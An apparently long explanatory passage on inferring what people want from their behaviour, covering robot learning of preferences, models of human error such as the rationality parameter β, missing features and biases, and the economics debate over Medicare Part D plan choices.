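The third task shows how a missing feature can escape notice. Some people who steered the cup away from their body also happened to steer it away from the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. β didn't reveal the mistake, because a feature on the robot's list could explain the path in place of the missing one. People whose paths ignored the laptop produced a low β, and the robot avoided being confident overall only because the demonstrations included both kinds of path.

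In the table task, people looked careless although they had done what the experimenters asked. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it at every point along the path. The best path by that measure drops straight to the table and then travels just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is smoother and more natural. A single demonstration like this did not clearly identify the right weights. The fix there is to better define a feature the robot already has.

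### Pushes that the robot cannot explain

People also correct robots by pushing them while they work. The robot has to respond quickly, which leaves no time for the full joint inference, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from the effort behind the push:

β̂ = k / (2λ × (effort of the actual push − least effort for the same effect))

Effort means the squared size of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is a constant. "The same effect" means the same change in the features in the robot's model. Suppose a woman pushes the arm sideways to keep it away from her body, and the cup also drops a little towards the table. A much lighter push straight down would have lowered the cup just as far. Her push was a very inefficient way to lower the cup, so β̂ is low. If she had pushed straight down, the two efforts would have been nearly equal and β̂ would have been high.

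Another 12 people each made single corrections by pushing the arm, and the experimenters then varied which features the robot knew about. β̂ was significantly higher when the push concerned a known feature (p = 0.0017). It was close to 0 for pushes about unknown features but varied widely for known ones, depending on how well people pushed, so a clumsy push about a known feature could resemble a push about an unknown one. The robot uses these results to turn each β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push, and it learns less when that probability is low.

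The main user study, also with 12 people, compared this robot, which estimated β, with one that learned fully from every push. When the robots knew the relevant feature, their performance did not differ significantly. When they didn't know it, estimating β significantly reduced the gap between the robot's path and the desired one (p = 0.001). Participants agreed that the robot estimating β learned fewer unwanted changes. But they did not rate it significantly higher on understanding what they wanted or on completing the task as they wished, which makes sense because it still hadn't learned the feature they cared about.

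The researchers obtained these results under favourable conditions. They showed each participant the desired path in advance and had calibrated β̂ on pushes whose purpose they knew. A robot in someone's home would have no labels giving the purpose of pushes that involve features nobody had thought of.

### What a robot does with a low β

At β = 0, every set of weights gives the same probability to whatever the person did. The demonstration therefore provides no evidence for one set over another, so the robot keeps its prior belief about the weights and carries on as if the person had done nothing.

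This is the right response to an accidental knock. But if the person is pushing the arm away from their body because the coffee is hot, the robot will treat the tenth push like the first and keep coming too close. In the cup-and-laptop example, a robot that learns nothing from the long routes takes the direct route and loses 1.386 units per trip if the laptop matters. The designer who blamed habit got the same result. A low β therefore has the same effect as a repair to the bias model, even when nobody has decided that the person was at fault.

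Bobu and colleagues also suggest that the robot could stop and ask for clarification when β is low under every set of weights. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does something similar. A person steers a simulated arm with a keyboard, and the robot guesses which of several known goals they have in mind and helps them reach it. It estimates a separate β for each goal from how far the path so far falls short of the best path there. The person's share of control is 1/β̂ for the most likely goal, capped at 1, so they have a quarter of the control when β̂ is 4 and all of it when β̂ is 1 or less.

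Zurek and colleagues tested this on a path towards a goal that was not on the robot's list. The probability of one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1, as in the invented case with a fixed β, because the robot compared only those goals. A system that shared control according to that probability would have taken over completely and steered to the wrong place. β̂ stayed low for every listed goal, so the new system left the person in charge. The new system then asked for demonstrations, learned a new reward function from them and added it to the list.

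This system always attributes a low β to a missing goal. That default is sensible when someone is trying a new task, but if a person is steering badly towards a goal the robot already knows, the robot could learn the bad steering as something they want. The first robot's usual mistake is the opposite, ignoring something the person does want.

### When a missing feature passes for noise

The biggest limitation Bobu and colleagues acknowledge is that a robot can lack the right feature and still explain the person's behaviour fairly well. It then mistakes the missing feature's effect for slight noise, as happened when people kept the robot away from both their bodies and the laptop.

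Richer reward functions make this worse, because some setting of a flexible one will usually make even a strange path look good, and β will stay high. A designer who adds features as a precaution therefore also makes β less likely to drop when a feature is missing. The only remedy proposed is more data, varied enough that no single wrong explanation fits all of it. The experiments used a simple task with only a few features, so they don't show how quickly β becomes less sensitive as features are added.

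They also say that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. A low β means that the Boltzmann formula and the known features together explain the behaviour badly, whether the person has a systematic bias or a concern that the features leave out. A low β is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it does not show whether to add features or change the model of how people choose.

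Work from 2026 makes the warning more specific. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own coefficient, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses feature-specific warnings to decide what to ask the person. But it assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features, so it cannot identify a feature missing from that list.

### Options the person did not have

β can also fall to 0 when no feature is missing and the person has made no mistake. Suppose that a colleague's bag blocks the direct route past the laptop on four trips in five, and that nobody records the bag. The person cares only about length and always takes the shortest route available. The record again shows the long route on 80% of trips, and a robot that thinks both routes were always open again gets its best fit at β = 0. A laptop feature would fit the record too, but it would send the robot the long way round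 on days when the direct route was clear. The designer needs to find out which routes were open.

Freedman and colleagues, who gave the example of the unnoticed peanuts, used simulated grids containing lava to study what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. The simulated person picked the best path from one set of options, and the robot interpreted that choice as if it came from another. Because β stayed fixed, the error could only affect the inferred reward function. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. The median loss was 0 for every type of error, but the average loss differed greatly between types.

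| How the two sets of options differed | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Both contain the best path; the robot's set is too small | 0.04 |
| Both contain the best path; the robot's set is too large | −0.04 |
| Both contain the best path; each also has paths the other lacks | −0.001 |
| The robot's set has all the person's paths plus a better one | 0.228 |
| Only the robot's set has the best path, and the person has paths the robot lacks | 2.059 |

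A few extreme cases, the worst with a loss of 24.7, raised the last average. In one example of this type, the person had only two poor paths and took the one with slightly less lava. Among the paths the robot considered, that one was the longest and had the most lava. The robot therefore inferred that the person preferred long paths with a lot of lava, the opposite of the truth.

Estimating β would probably not have prevented this. Under the true reward function, the person seems to have picked the worst option, so the best-fitting β is 0. The same choice seems to be the best option under the reversed reward function, which fits very well with a high β. Joint inference would therefore rate the reversed reward function as more likely unless the designer had ruled it out. Bobu and colleagues ruled out such reversals in their demonstration experiments by allowing only weights of zero or more.

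Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards assuming too many options, because that error was mild on average. Their most realistic example is evidence against this. The simulated person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the path, so they considered only paths that finished there, all of which crossed lava. The robot also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. With that one extra path in its set, the robot's loss was 0.666. The other choice sets were random, which Freedman and colleagues accept is unrealistic, so this case deserves more weight than it would get in the averages.

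### Wrong beliefs about how the world works

People can also choose sensibly based on mistaken beliefs about what their actions do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) tested this by simulating a user who moved around a grid of 49 squares with mixed-up direction buttons. The user might press the button they believed meant left and move down instead. Standard IRL, which assumes that the user knows what the buttons do, learned the wrong rewards. When the researchers first estimated the user's beliefs about the buttons and gave IRL those estimates, it learned accurate rewards.

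To estimate those beliefs, they watched the user perform tasks whose rewards they already knew. Any behaviour the known reward doesn't explain can then be attributed to the user's beliefs. One task is not enough, because any behaviour on it can be explained by assuming the user believes every button leads straight to the target. Across several tasks with different targets, a single set of beliefs has to explain all the behaviour, and the estimates became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. Learning rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, a result the team connects to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

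They then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, the game that Hong and colleagues later used. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The researchers tried different versions of the game's physics, and the ones that best explained how people played ran more slowly than the real game. Their system used the slower physics to infer where a player was trying to go, then chose the action that would take the craft there in the real game. With its help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

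The improvement is good evidence that the inferred physics was useful, but weaker evidence that players believed the game worked that way. A player who understood the game perfectly but reacted slowly might also play as if it ran more slowly. The assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help such a player too. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people may know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

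When the rewards are known, the designer can study a person's errors while holding their values fixed. The record of cup-carrying trips doesn't allow this, and the method usually became too difficult when the rewards were unknown. The method also assumes that people want only what the task rewards. Someone told to carry a cup by the shortest route may still keep it away from the laptop, and the designer would then record a real concern as a mistaken belief.

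## Studies of added features that fit human error

The opposite mistake is to treat a person's errors as part of what they want. A designer sees that the model predicts some choices badly, suspects a missing feature and adds one to the reward function. If those choices came from a habit or a lapse, the new feature may fit them anyway. A system that maximises this reward function then pursues the person's mistakes as goals. People who rate chatbot answers can cause the same problem if they tend to favour long or flattering ones.

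### Counting the adjustable numbers

In an invented case, a person carries cups across three tables, each with a direct route and a longer one. They care only about length, each metre lowers a route's value to them by one unit, and β is 1. At the third table, a habit worth 3 units leads them to take the longer route. The designer doesn't know about the habit, but the record lists the chairs and lamps beside each direct route. The person doesn't care about the chairs or the lamps.

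| Table | Metres saved by the direct route | Chairs beside it | Lamps beside it | Share of direct trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 12% |

With length as the only feature, the best-fitting weight is 0.43 per metre, less than half the true value. The model predicts direct trips 60%, 70% and 60% of the time, a poor fit that scores 0.651 on the earlier measure (lower is better). The designer then adds chairs and lamps. The model now has three weights, and it matches the three log-odds (1, 2 and −2) exactly with +7 for each metre saved, −3 for each chair and −9 for each lamp. The score falls to 0.438, the lowest any model could reach on these shares.

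Adding the features makes the model fit the person's choices better, but the robot then chooses worse routes. With length alone, the robot takes the direct route at every table, which is what the person wants. With the added features, it takes the long route at the third table and loses one unit per trip. At a new table, the direct route saves 2 m but passes one chair and two lamps, so the robot scores it at 14 − 3 − 18 = −7 relative to the long route. It therefore takes the long route there too, although the person has no habit at that table.

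Chairs and lamps have no special role here. Almost any two columns of numbers would give a perfect fit, because three equations in three unknowns have a solution whatever the person did. (The exception is a column that merely repeats some combination of the others.)

The same count applies to larger problems. Ten situations with four options each give 30 log-odds, three per situation. They also have 40 rewards, or 30 once the analyst sets one option's reward to zero in each situation. There are then as many unknown rewards as log-odds, so some set of rewards fits any behaviour. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) describes an unrestricted model of this kind as having no empirical content. The discount factor is a thirty-first unknown, and the analyst can pick any value for it and still find rewards that fit.

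A model becomes testable when the analyst assumes that some rewards are equal across situations. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction. In the paper's simplest example, a person has two options in each of two situations, and the rewards are the same in both situations. The model then predicts the same choices in both, so different choices would refute it.

*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) measures how undetermined the rewards remain by subtracting the number of independent restrictions from the number of unknown rewards. In one of its models, an extra restriction on a payoff lowers this difference by one but doesn't help determine the discount factor. A designer can therefore add an assumption that makes the answer look more definite without making the model easier to refute.

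### One hidden variable per episode

A hidden variable for each episode makes a perfect fit even easier. An episode is one continuous run of decisions, such as a trip or a hospital stay. Suppose the model gives each trip across a table its own number and adds that number to the reward of the long route. It can then reproduce the whole record by using a large positive number for every long trip and a large negative one for every direct trip. Each number might represent a laptop on the table that day, or only a lapse of attention.

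Benac and colleagues use such a variable to estimate how much information a dataset may lack. In their example of the hospital dataset without blood pressure, a variable for each patient can supply the missing reason for Treatment A by raising its reward for the patients who received it. Because such variables could encode every action in the dataset, Benac and colleagues look for the smallest ones that will do:

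minimise Σ‖zₙ‖, subject to total mismatch ≤ ζ

Here zₙ is the hidden variable for episode n, ‖zₙ‖ is its size, and ζ is the largest mismatch between recorded and predicted actions that the analyst will accept. With every zₙ at zero, this is ordinary IRL, which can reduce the mismatch only to some minimum. If ζ is set below that minimum, some of the zₙ must be nonzero.

As with β and the weights, the size of zₙ means nothing until the analyst fixes its scale. Benac and colleagues do this by letting zₙ enter the reward in only one way:

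r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ)·zₙ(k, a)

The shared reward r̄ is a neural network used in every episode. Each κ is a bump function that equals 1 when the recorded observations x are at a centre μₖ and fades with distance from it. The coefficient zₙ(k, a) raises or lowers the reward of action a near that centre, in episode n only. The size of zₙ is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. It counts once per episode, so one coefficient can affect many decisions in a hospital stay without being counted again.

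In phase 1 of training, every zₙ is zero and the algorithm fits the shared reward to explain as much of the behaviour as possible. In phase 2, it freezes the shared reward and fits the zₙ, with a penalty on their size. It also adjusts the critic, a network that estimates the long-run value of each action, and the centres of the bumps. An unrestricted critic could memorise the actions and leave the zₙ near zero. One term in the training objective therefore keeps the critic consistent with the rewards, and another keeps it close to its phase 1 version whenever zₙ is zero.

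### Navigation, cancer treatment and intensive care

Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, simulated cancer treatment and real intensive-care records. The table shows the share of recorded actions that each model matched. The navigation figures cover only the places where the hidden information affects the choice.

| Data | What the model could see | Ordinary IRL | With zₙ | Average size of zₙ |
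|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden choice | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked choices | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent choices | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but one tissue measure | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
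| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In the navigation tasks, a simulated expert moves to the centre of a square and then turns left or right, depending on a fact hidden from the model. Some tasks add another turn further on. The perturbation is about as large for two turns as for one if the same hidden fact decides both, but more than twice as large if separate facts decide them. The zₙ fall into groups that match the hidden facts, with two groups in the tasks with one fact and four in the task with two. Away from the turns, ordinary IRL already matched at least 99.6% of the actions.

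The cancer simulator covers 30 monthly decisions on whether to give chemotherapy for a slow-growing brain tumour. The perturbation grew as the researchers hid more information from the model. When the model was given only the month, ordinary IRL made most of its errors around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method placed its large perturbations near those months. The method can therefore show where in a treatment the recorded variables fail to explain the decisions.

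The intensive-care data cover about 100,000 recorded steps from 1,684 stays by adults with dangerously low blood pressure. At each step, clinicians gave fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. Adding weakly predictive variables to a model that used only time hardly changed the size of the perturbation, but adding all the recorded variables reduced it by 59%. This is good evidence that the clinicians were responding to those variables, and that part of the larger perturbation compensated for information the model lacked.

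The 89.4% match is much weaker evidence. The intensive-care model uses 30 bumps and four actions, so each stay has 120 coefficients. That is about 202,000 coefficients for 100,000 decisions, or two per decision, although the penalty keeps many of them near zero. The algorithm also fits each stay's coefficients to the same actions used to measure the match. The model matched slightly more actions when given only the time (90.2%) than when given every recorded variable (89.4%), so the match depends more on the model's flexibility than on the patient data.

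Benac and colleagues compare their figure with the 50–60% that the strongest earlier model-based methods reached on the same task. Their method has a large advantage in that comparison because it fits separate coefficients to every stay.

### Doctors who know more and doctors who make mistakes

A large perturbation indicates missing information only if the clinicians chose well, which Benac and colleagues assume. Their simulated experts were designed to choose well, and none of their experiments included an expert who had all the information and still made mistakes.

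Suppose each patient in the blood-pressure example receives one treatment, and zₙ is a single number added to the reward of A. Three quarters of the patients received B, so the shared reward is higher for B than for A by ln 3 = 1.099. The analyst wants the model to give every recorded treatment a probability of 90%, which requires its reward to exceed that of the other treatment by ln 9 = 2.197.

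- For a patient who received B, the gap has to grow from 1.099 to 2.197, so zₙ has a size of 1.099.
- For a patient who received A, the gap has to move from 1.099 in favour of B to 2.197 in favour of A, so zₙ has a size of 3.296.

The average size of the perturbation is 0.25 × 3.296 + 0.75 × 1.099 = 1.648. At a second hospital, B is better for everyone, but the doctors give A to a quarter of their patients by mistake. The records are identical to the first hospital's, and so is the average perturbation. But zₙ represents a good reason for choosing A at the first hospital and a mistake at the second, where a system that maximised the perturbed reward would give those patients the wrong treatment again.

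Records with many decisions per patient contain more information. If a patient's blood pressure is low throughout a stay, one coefficient can explain every choice of A. Mistakes scattered at random through the stay would need several coefficients, just as independent turns did in the navigation task. A small perturbation that explains the choices in a long stay therefore suggests a stable cause. But that cause could be a doctor's habit of always choosing the same drug rather than a fact about the patient, and this pattern can't distinguish the two.

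The remaining perturbation of 5.63 in the intensive-care data could come from unrecorded bedside observations, differences in habit between clinicians, or mistakes. Benac and colleagues use the perturbation only to describe the dataset, and suggest that analysts who find a large one collect better data or treat later results with caution. That advice is sound whatever the cause, but problems would arise if a designer took zₙ to be something the clinicians wanted.

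### Temptation that looks like taste

Some errors are easy to mistake for preferences because they follow a regular pattern. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette.

Evans and colleagues study hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. If both payments come 30 days later, they are worth 100/31 = $3.23 and 110/32 = $3.44 today, and the person prefers to wait for the larger one. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

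The same reversal can happen during a walk. Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 8 to Alice and a donut is worth 5. She starts eight steps from the café and five from a donut shop on the way. At the start, the café is worth 8/9 = 0.89 to her and the donut 5/6 = 0.83, so she sets off for the café. At the shop door, the donut is worth 5 and the café, three steps further on, is worth 8/4 = 2, so she goes into the shop. Evans and colleagues use "naive" for a person who doesn't foresee this reversal and "sophisticated" for one who does. A sophisticated person with the same tastes takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop.

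They gave their model three walks by one person, who ended at the donut shop twice and once took the longer route to the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that this person prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model, which allows for both naive and sophisticated planning, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. The detour is the main evidence, because someone who preferred donuts would have no reason to walk further to avoid them.

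A designer could explain the same walks by adding a feature for food within easy reach. An assistant that maximised the resulting reward would lead the person past the donut shop, which the person took the longer route to avoid.

The figure of 0.59 depends on the model's assumptions, and it rises if the model starts with a lower probability of very noisy choices. The model also assumes that the donut and the café are worth the same on every walk, which is an exclusion restriction. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains why such restrictions matter. A model that allows for present bias leaves the rewards undetermined, as simpler models do, but if exclusion restrictions determine how the person discounts the future, only one set of rewards fits the choices.

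Evans and colleagues also asked people to judge the same behaviour. The 50 people who saw the three walks were almost evenly split, with 54% thinking the person preferred the café. In another experiment, 120 people saw a single walk after two earlier ones that suggested a preference for the café, and they rated temptation, or its avoidance, as the best explanation. Other participants, who saw no earlier walks and weren't told that the walker knew which places were open, more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences. People recognised the bias more readily when they had separate evidence of what the person wanted.

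### What a correct bias model is worth

Treating a biased person as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring their behaviour. *Human irrationality* tested this in small random decision problems with 64 possible reward functions, where a system that learns nothing gives the true one a probability of 1/64. When the system assumed Boltzmann rationality but the simulated person had a systematic bias, the behaviour sometimes led it to favour the wrong rewards, and it would have done better to keep its starting beliefs.

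With the correct bias model, a robot can learn from the person's errors. In the paper's driving simulation, a simulated driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead and had one of four possible reward functions. The robot knew how far ahead the driver planned. The driver who planned 7 steps ahead merged between two cars under all four reward functions, so the robot learned almost nothing about which one was true. The driver who planned 3 steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Seeing which one the driver did gave the robot about as much information as narrowing four candidates to two.

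If a designer explained the swerve by adding a feature for driving off the road, the robot would mistake the driver's planning error for a goal. A robot with the right bias model learns from the same swerve that the driver wants to go faster.

In the random problems, every type of irrationality except one had some setting that made inference easier than it was with a perfectly rational person, given enough data. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. The system knew both the type and the degree of the bias, so these results show the most that a correct bias model could offer. The results for partly wrong bias models are probably more useful in practice. A system that knew the type of bias but misjudged its degree often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did one that knew the person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it.

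### People who are still learning

A person's behaviour can also change because they are learning what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who tries several film genres before deciding they enjoy thrillers most. Earlier methods that model human error mostly assume that the person follows the same rule throughout. A designer who lets the reward vary from week to week will fit the viewer's choices very well and conclude that the viewer's values have changed.

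Suppose a viewer chooses between thrillers and comedies, and picks thrillers 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the time in the first four weeks. The log-odds of picking a thriller rise from 0 to 1.386, or about 0.46 per week. A model that assumes a steady trend in taste predicts 96% thrillers by week 8. If the viewer was only learning and has now finished, the share will stay at 80%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a simple average can work for such a viewer. They assume that the person applies the Boltzmann formula with a known β to their current estimates of the options' values, and that these estimates approach the truth quickly enough. The system counts all the choices so far and finds the rewards that would produce those shares. For this viewer, the average share of thrillers is 65% after four weeks, 77% after 20 and 79.4% after 100. With β at 1, the inferred gap in value grows from 0.62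 to 1.21 and then to 1.35, approaching the true gap of 1.386.

They prove much less for what they call a no-regret learner, whose average loss per decision compared with the best option shrinks towards zero. The system can learn which option is best in each situation, but generally nothing about how much the person likes the others. For example, someone who always picks A might like every option equally, or might like only A. Knowing the best option is enough to help the person with the same choice again, but not to help them choose when A is unavailable.

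These results are theoretical, with no experiments on people. They also assume that the true values stay the same, so the averaging method would respond too slowly to a real change of taste. The viewer's first four weeks could equally well reflect learning or changing values. Later weeks can help distinguish the two because learning should level off, but a change of taste may level off too.

### Penalties, frozen rewards and limits on flexibility

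With a penalty on added terms, the model is fitted to explain as much as it can without them. The strength of the penalty determines how much of the person's behaviour the reward function absorbs. In the calculation with one treatment per patient, raising zₙ increases log p at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the recorded treatment. If the penalty is α per unit of zₙ, the algorithm stops raising zₙ when 1 − p equals α. The 90% probability in that calculation therefore corresponds to α = 0.1.

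| Penalty α | Size for patients given B | Size for patients given A | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.099 | 3.296 | 1.648 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 2.197 | 0.549 |
| 0.75 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same records can thus give an average perturbation of 1.648 or none. Perturbation sizes are comparable only when the penalty and the scale of the rewards stay the same. A penalty also applies equally to a good reason and a mistake of the same size, so a strong penalty suppresses both.

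Freezing the shared reward prevents one clinician's unusual decisions in phase 2 from changing the goals that the model attributes to everyone, but it does not protect against mistakes that everyone makes. If all the doctors at a hospital give too much fluid, the shared reward will favour too much fluid by the end of phase 1, and freezing it will preserve the error. No perturbation would reveal the error, because the shared reward already explains the decisions.

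Designers can also limit how much a hidden variable can fit. The economic models that Rawat and Rust survey include a hidden number for every option at every decision, far more than the method of Benac and colleagues uses. Instead of estimating each number, the analyst assumes that they are independent random draws from a known type of distribution, averages over them, and estimates only their overall scale. Such numbers can explain scattered choices but not a recurring pattern, so a habit at one table would still show up as a poor fit.

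Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, recommend similar discipline in models of travel. They warn that a flexible reward function can absorb measurement errors, congestion and route closures. They advise stating separately which options were open, how the data were recorded and how the rewards are scaled, and using machine learning within those limits.

Every such limit increases the risk of leaving out something the person cares about. In the example of the three tables, if the designer allows only length as a feature and requires a metre to be worth the same at every table, the model can't fit the third table. Like a low β, this misfit doesn't show whether the person has a habit there or dislikes the lamp.

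## Records of decisions by judges, doctors and insurance buyers

When someone chooses in a way that economists' models don't predict, economists also have to ask whether the person made a mistake or weighed something missing from the records. They often have evidence that the robot studies lacked, because their records include the outcomes of decisions, such as how much an insurance plan cost its buyer, whether a released defendant returned to court, or whether a patient had a heart attack.

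### Older Americans choosing drug insurance

Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans over 65, began covering prescription drugs in 2006 under a programme called Part D. Private companies sold the insurance, and the typical buyer had more than 40 stand-alone plans to choose from. Each plan charged a premium, which buyers knew in advance, and buyers also paid part of the cost of their drugs. The standard plan paid nothing towards a middle band of yearly spending, known as the donut hole, but some plans covered it.

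Buyers pay both the premiums and the pharmacy bills, so they should care about them equally. Abaluck and Gruber (2011), in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, used pharmacy claims to work out what each of 477,393 people would have paid under every plan available to them, assuming they would have taken the same drugs. Only 12.2% had chosen the cheapest plan, and on average people could have saved 30.9% of their spending by switching to it. Someone who fears a large bill might sensibly pay more for a plan with steadier costs, but the typical buyer could still have saved 23.3% among plans whose costs varied no more than those of the plan they had picked.

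To see where the money went, Abaluck and Gruber fitted a model with the same form as the Boltzmann formula:

value = a·premium + b·drug costs + c·variance + d·(plan features) + e·quality + noise

Drug costs are what the buyer pays at the pharmacy, and the variance comes from the bills of 200 people with similar spending the year before. The plan features include the deductible (the amount a buyer pays before the insurance starts) and donut-hole cover. A well-informed buyer should satisfy three conditions:

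- a = b, because a dollar of premium and a dollar of drug costs are worth the same.
- d = 0, because a deductible matters only through the bills it leads to, and the model already includes those.
- c < 0, because most people prefer less risk.

The buyers failed all three. In the version with the most controls, $100 of premium had a weight of −0.522 and $100 of drug costs a weight of −0.097, so buyers treated a dollar of premium as if it were $5.40 of drug costs. Suppose one plan costs $100 more in premium than another but saves $300 in drug costs. With these weights, 44% of buyers would choose the better plan, compared with 74% if drug costs had the same weight as premiums.

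Buyers also paid over $300 more for full donut-hole cover than it was worth to them in lower bills, although it reduced the average bill by only about $99. They gave almost no weight to variance in their bills, but Abaluck and Gruber rely less on that result because risk is hard to measure.

Noise could explain part of the gap between the weights on premiums and drug costs. The model uses people's actual bills, which they could not fully foresee, and noise in a measure pulls its estimated weight towards zero. In a simple linear regression, more than four fifths of the variation in drug costs would have to be noise to shrink a weight of 0.522 to 0.097. Abaluck and Gruber also simulated rational buyers with various measurement errors. The simulated buyers sometimes seemed to violate the conditions, but always by less than the real ones.

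Abaluck and Gruber estimated that buyers' welfare would have been 27% higher if they had all chosen rationally. They concluded that limiting the menu to the three plans with the lowest average cost would probably have helped. An earlier study had found sizeable losses from a shorter menu, but it assumed that older people choose optimally, under which removing options can only do harm.

### The comment and the reply

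Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016) disputed this reading in a comment under the same title. They found that 79% of decisions from 2006 to 2010 satisfied the basic axioms of consumer theory for someone with full information, and that a model without psychological biases better predicted choices in new data. They used Medicare's claims records, which cover everyone enrolled, while the 2011 study had about a third of pharmacy claims. Abaluck and Gruber (2016) replied in the same issue of the journal, using the same records.

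The new records contradict one of the most striking results from 2011, when about 10% of buyers at every level of drug spending seemed to take donut-hole cover, as if nobody considered whether they would need it. In the complete records, the share rises with spending, and Abaluck and Gruber accept that their graph overstated the case. They add that the cover would have saved money for 14.6% of buyers, but only 22% of these bought it. The rest of this group lost $590 on average by going without. Only about half of the people who would have saved could have predicted it, but just 24% of those bought the cover.

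The two sides also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Ketcham and colleagues looked for choices that no reasonable preferences could justify, meaning that another plan was at least as good on every attribute a buyer might care about. This test rarely labels a good choice as a mistake, but Abaluck and Gruber object that it also misses most bad choices. If a plan would save someone thousands of dollars but has a very slightly lower quality rating, the test doesn't count choosing the more expensive plan as a mistake. If brand is included as an attribute, the test also accepts choosing any brand over any other. In 2006, more than 5% of buyers could have saved over $1,000 with a different plan.

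Even within a single brand, which typically sold only two or three plans, 38% of the buyers who could make this kind of mistake chose a plan that was worse than another on both cost and risk. Random choice would have produced 46%. The actual share fell to 23% by 2010.

Ketcham and colleagues also calculated that a typical buyer would need to value a plan's unrecorded qualities at only $47 to justify their choice. Abaluck and Gruber reply with a counterexample in which someone buys plan A, although plan B costs $10 less with slightly lower risk and plan C costs $300 less with the same risk. Valuing A's unrecorded qualities at a little over $10 would explain passing over B, but passing over C would require a value of more than $300. Their objection seems right, because a preference justifies a choice only if it makes the chosen option better than all the others. By their measure, the median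 buyer could have saved $166 without taking on more risk, and the mean saving was $246.

In another test, Ketcham and colleagues counted how many times each letter or digit appeared in a plan's encrypted identification code and added these counts as features. They argued that the counts should not matter if the model was sound, because buyers could not have wanted them. In Abaluck and Gruber's version of the model, one extra "x" lowered a plan's apparent value by $71 and one extra "d" raised it by $31, compared with $351 for full donut-hole cover. Abaluck and Gruber reply that Medicare did not assign the codes at random, so a letter could reflect something real, such as how early the insurer applied.

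That may be so, but if a meaningless letter can pick up the effect of an unrecorded attribute, a deductible might too. Abaluck and Gruber say their conclusions assume only that the attributes in the model are unrelated to those left out. The letters don't refute that assumption, but they make it harder to accept without evidence.

### Which parts of a choice count as wants

Abaluck and Gruber use all the terms in their model to predict choices, but only some of them to judge whether a buyer chose well. For that judgment, they count premiums and drug costs, weighted equally, along with risk and rated quality, and leave out the effect of brand and whatever the model cannot explain. In value inference, the terms they count would be the reward function, and those they leave out would belong to the bias model.

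Ketcham and colleagues objected that counting everything unexplained as error guarantees that the average buyer will appear to make costly mistakes. Abaluck and Gruber responded by moving terms from one group to the other.

| What buyers want besides low cost, low risk and rated quality | Estimated loss from poor choices, as a share of costs |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 19.6% |
| Whatever the model leaves unexplained | 16.4% |
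| Their brand | 24.3% |
| Both | 9.4% |

These four rows come from the same records, but the highest estimated loss is more than double the lowest. The difference comes entirely from what the analyst counts as a want. Counting brand alone makes buyers look worse because the model measures a brand's appeal by how many people choose it. If half of all buyers choose one brand, the model assigns it a high value, and everyone who chose another brand seems to have given that value up. Abaluck and Gruber prefer the first row because they think brand loyalty mostly reflects inattention or rules of thumb, a judgement that can't be confirmed from the records.

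They also tested attributes that the model might have lacked. The loss was 19.4% when they removed everyone who bought drugs by mail, 19.5% when they added the share of pharmacies that each plan covered, and 19.6% when they added the share of a person's drugs that needed the insurer's prior approval. These attributes therefore explain almost none of the loss, but the tests do not rule out an attribute that nobody suggested.

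Abaluck and Gruber (2011), in *Heterogeneity in Choice Inconsistencies Among the Elderly*, also found that people underweighted drug costs to a similar degree regardless of age, gender or expected spending. Ketcham and colleagues took the lack of a link with cognitive ability as a sign that the model was wrong. Abaluck and Gruber reply that few people of any age can work out their drug costs under 40 plans. The pattern fits both explanations, so it does little to settle the dispute.

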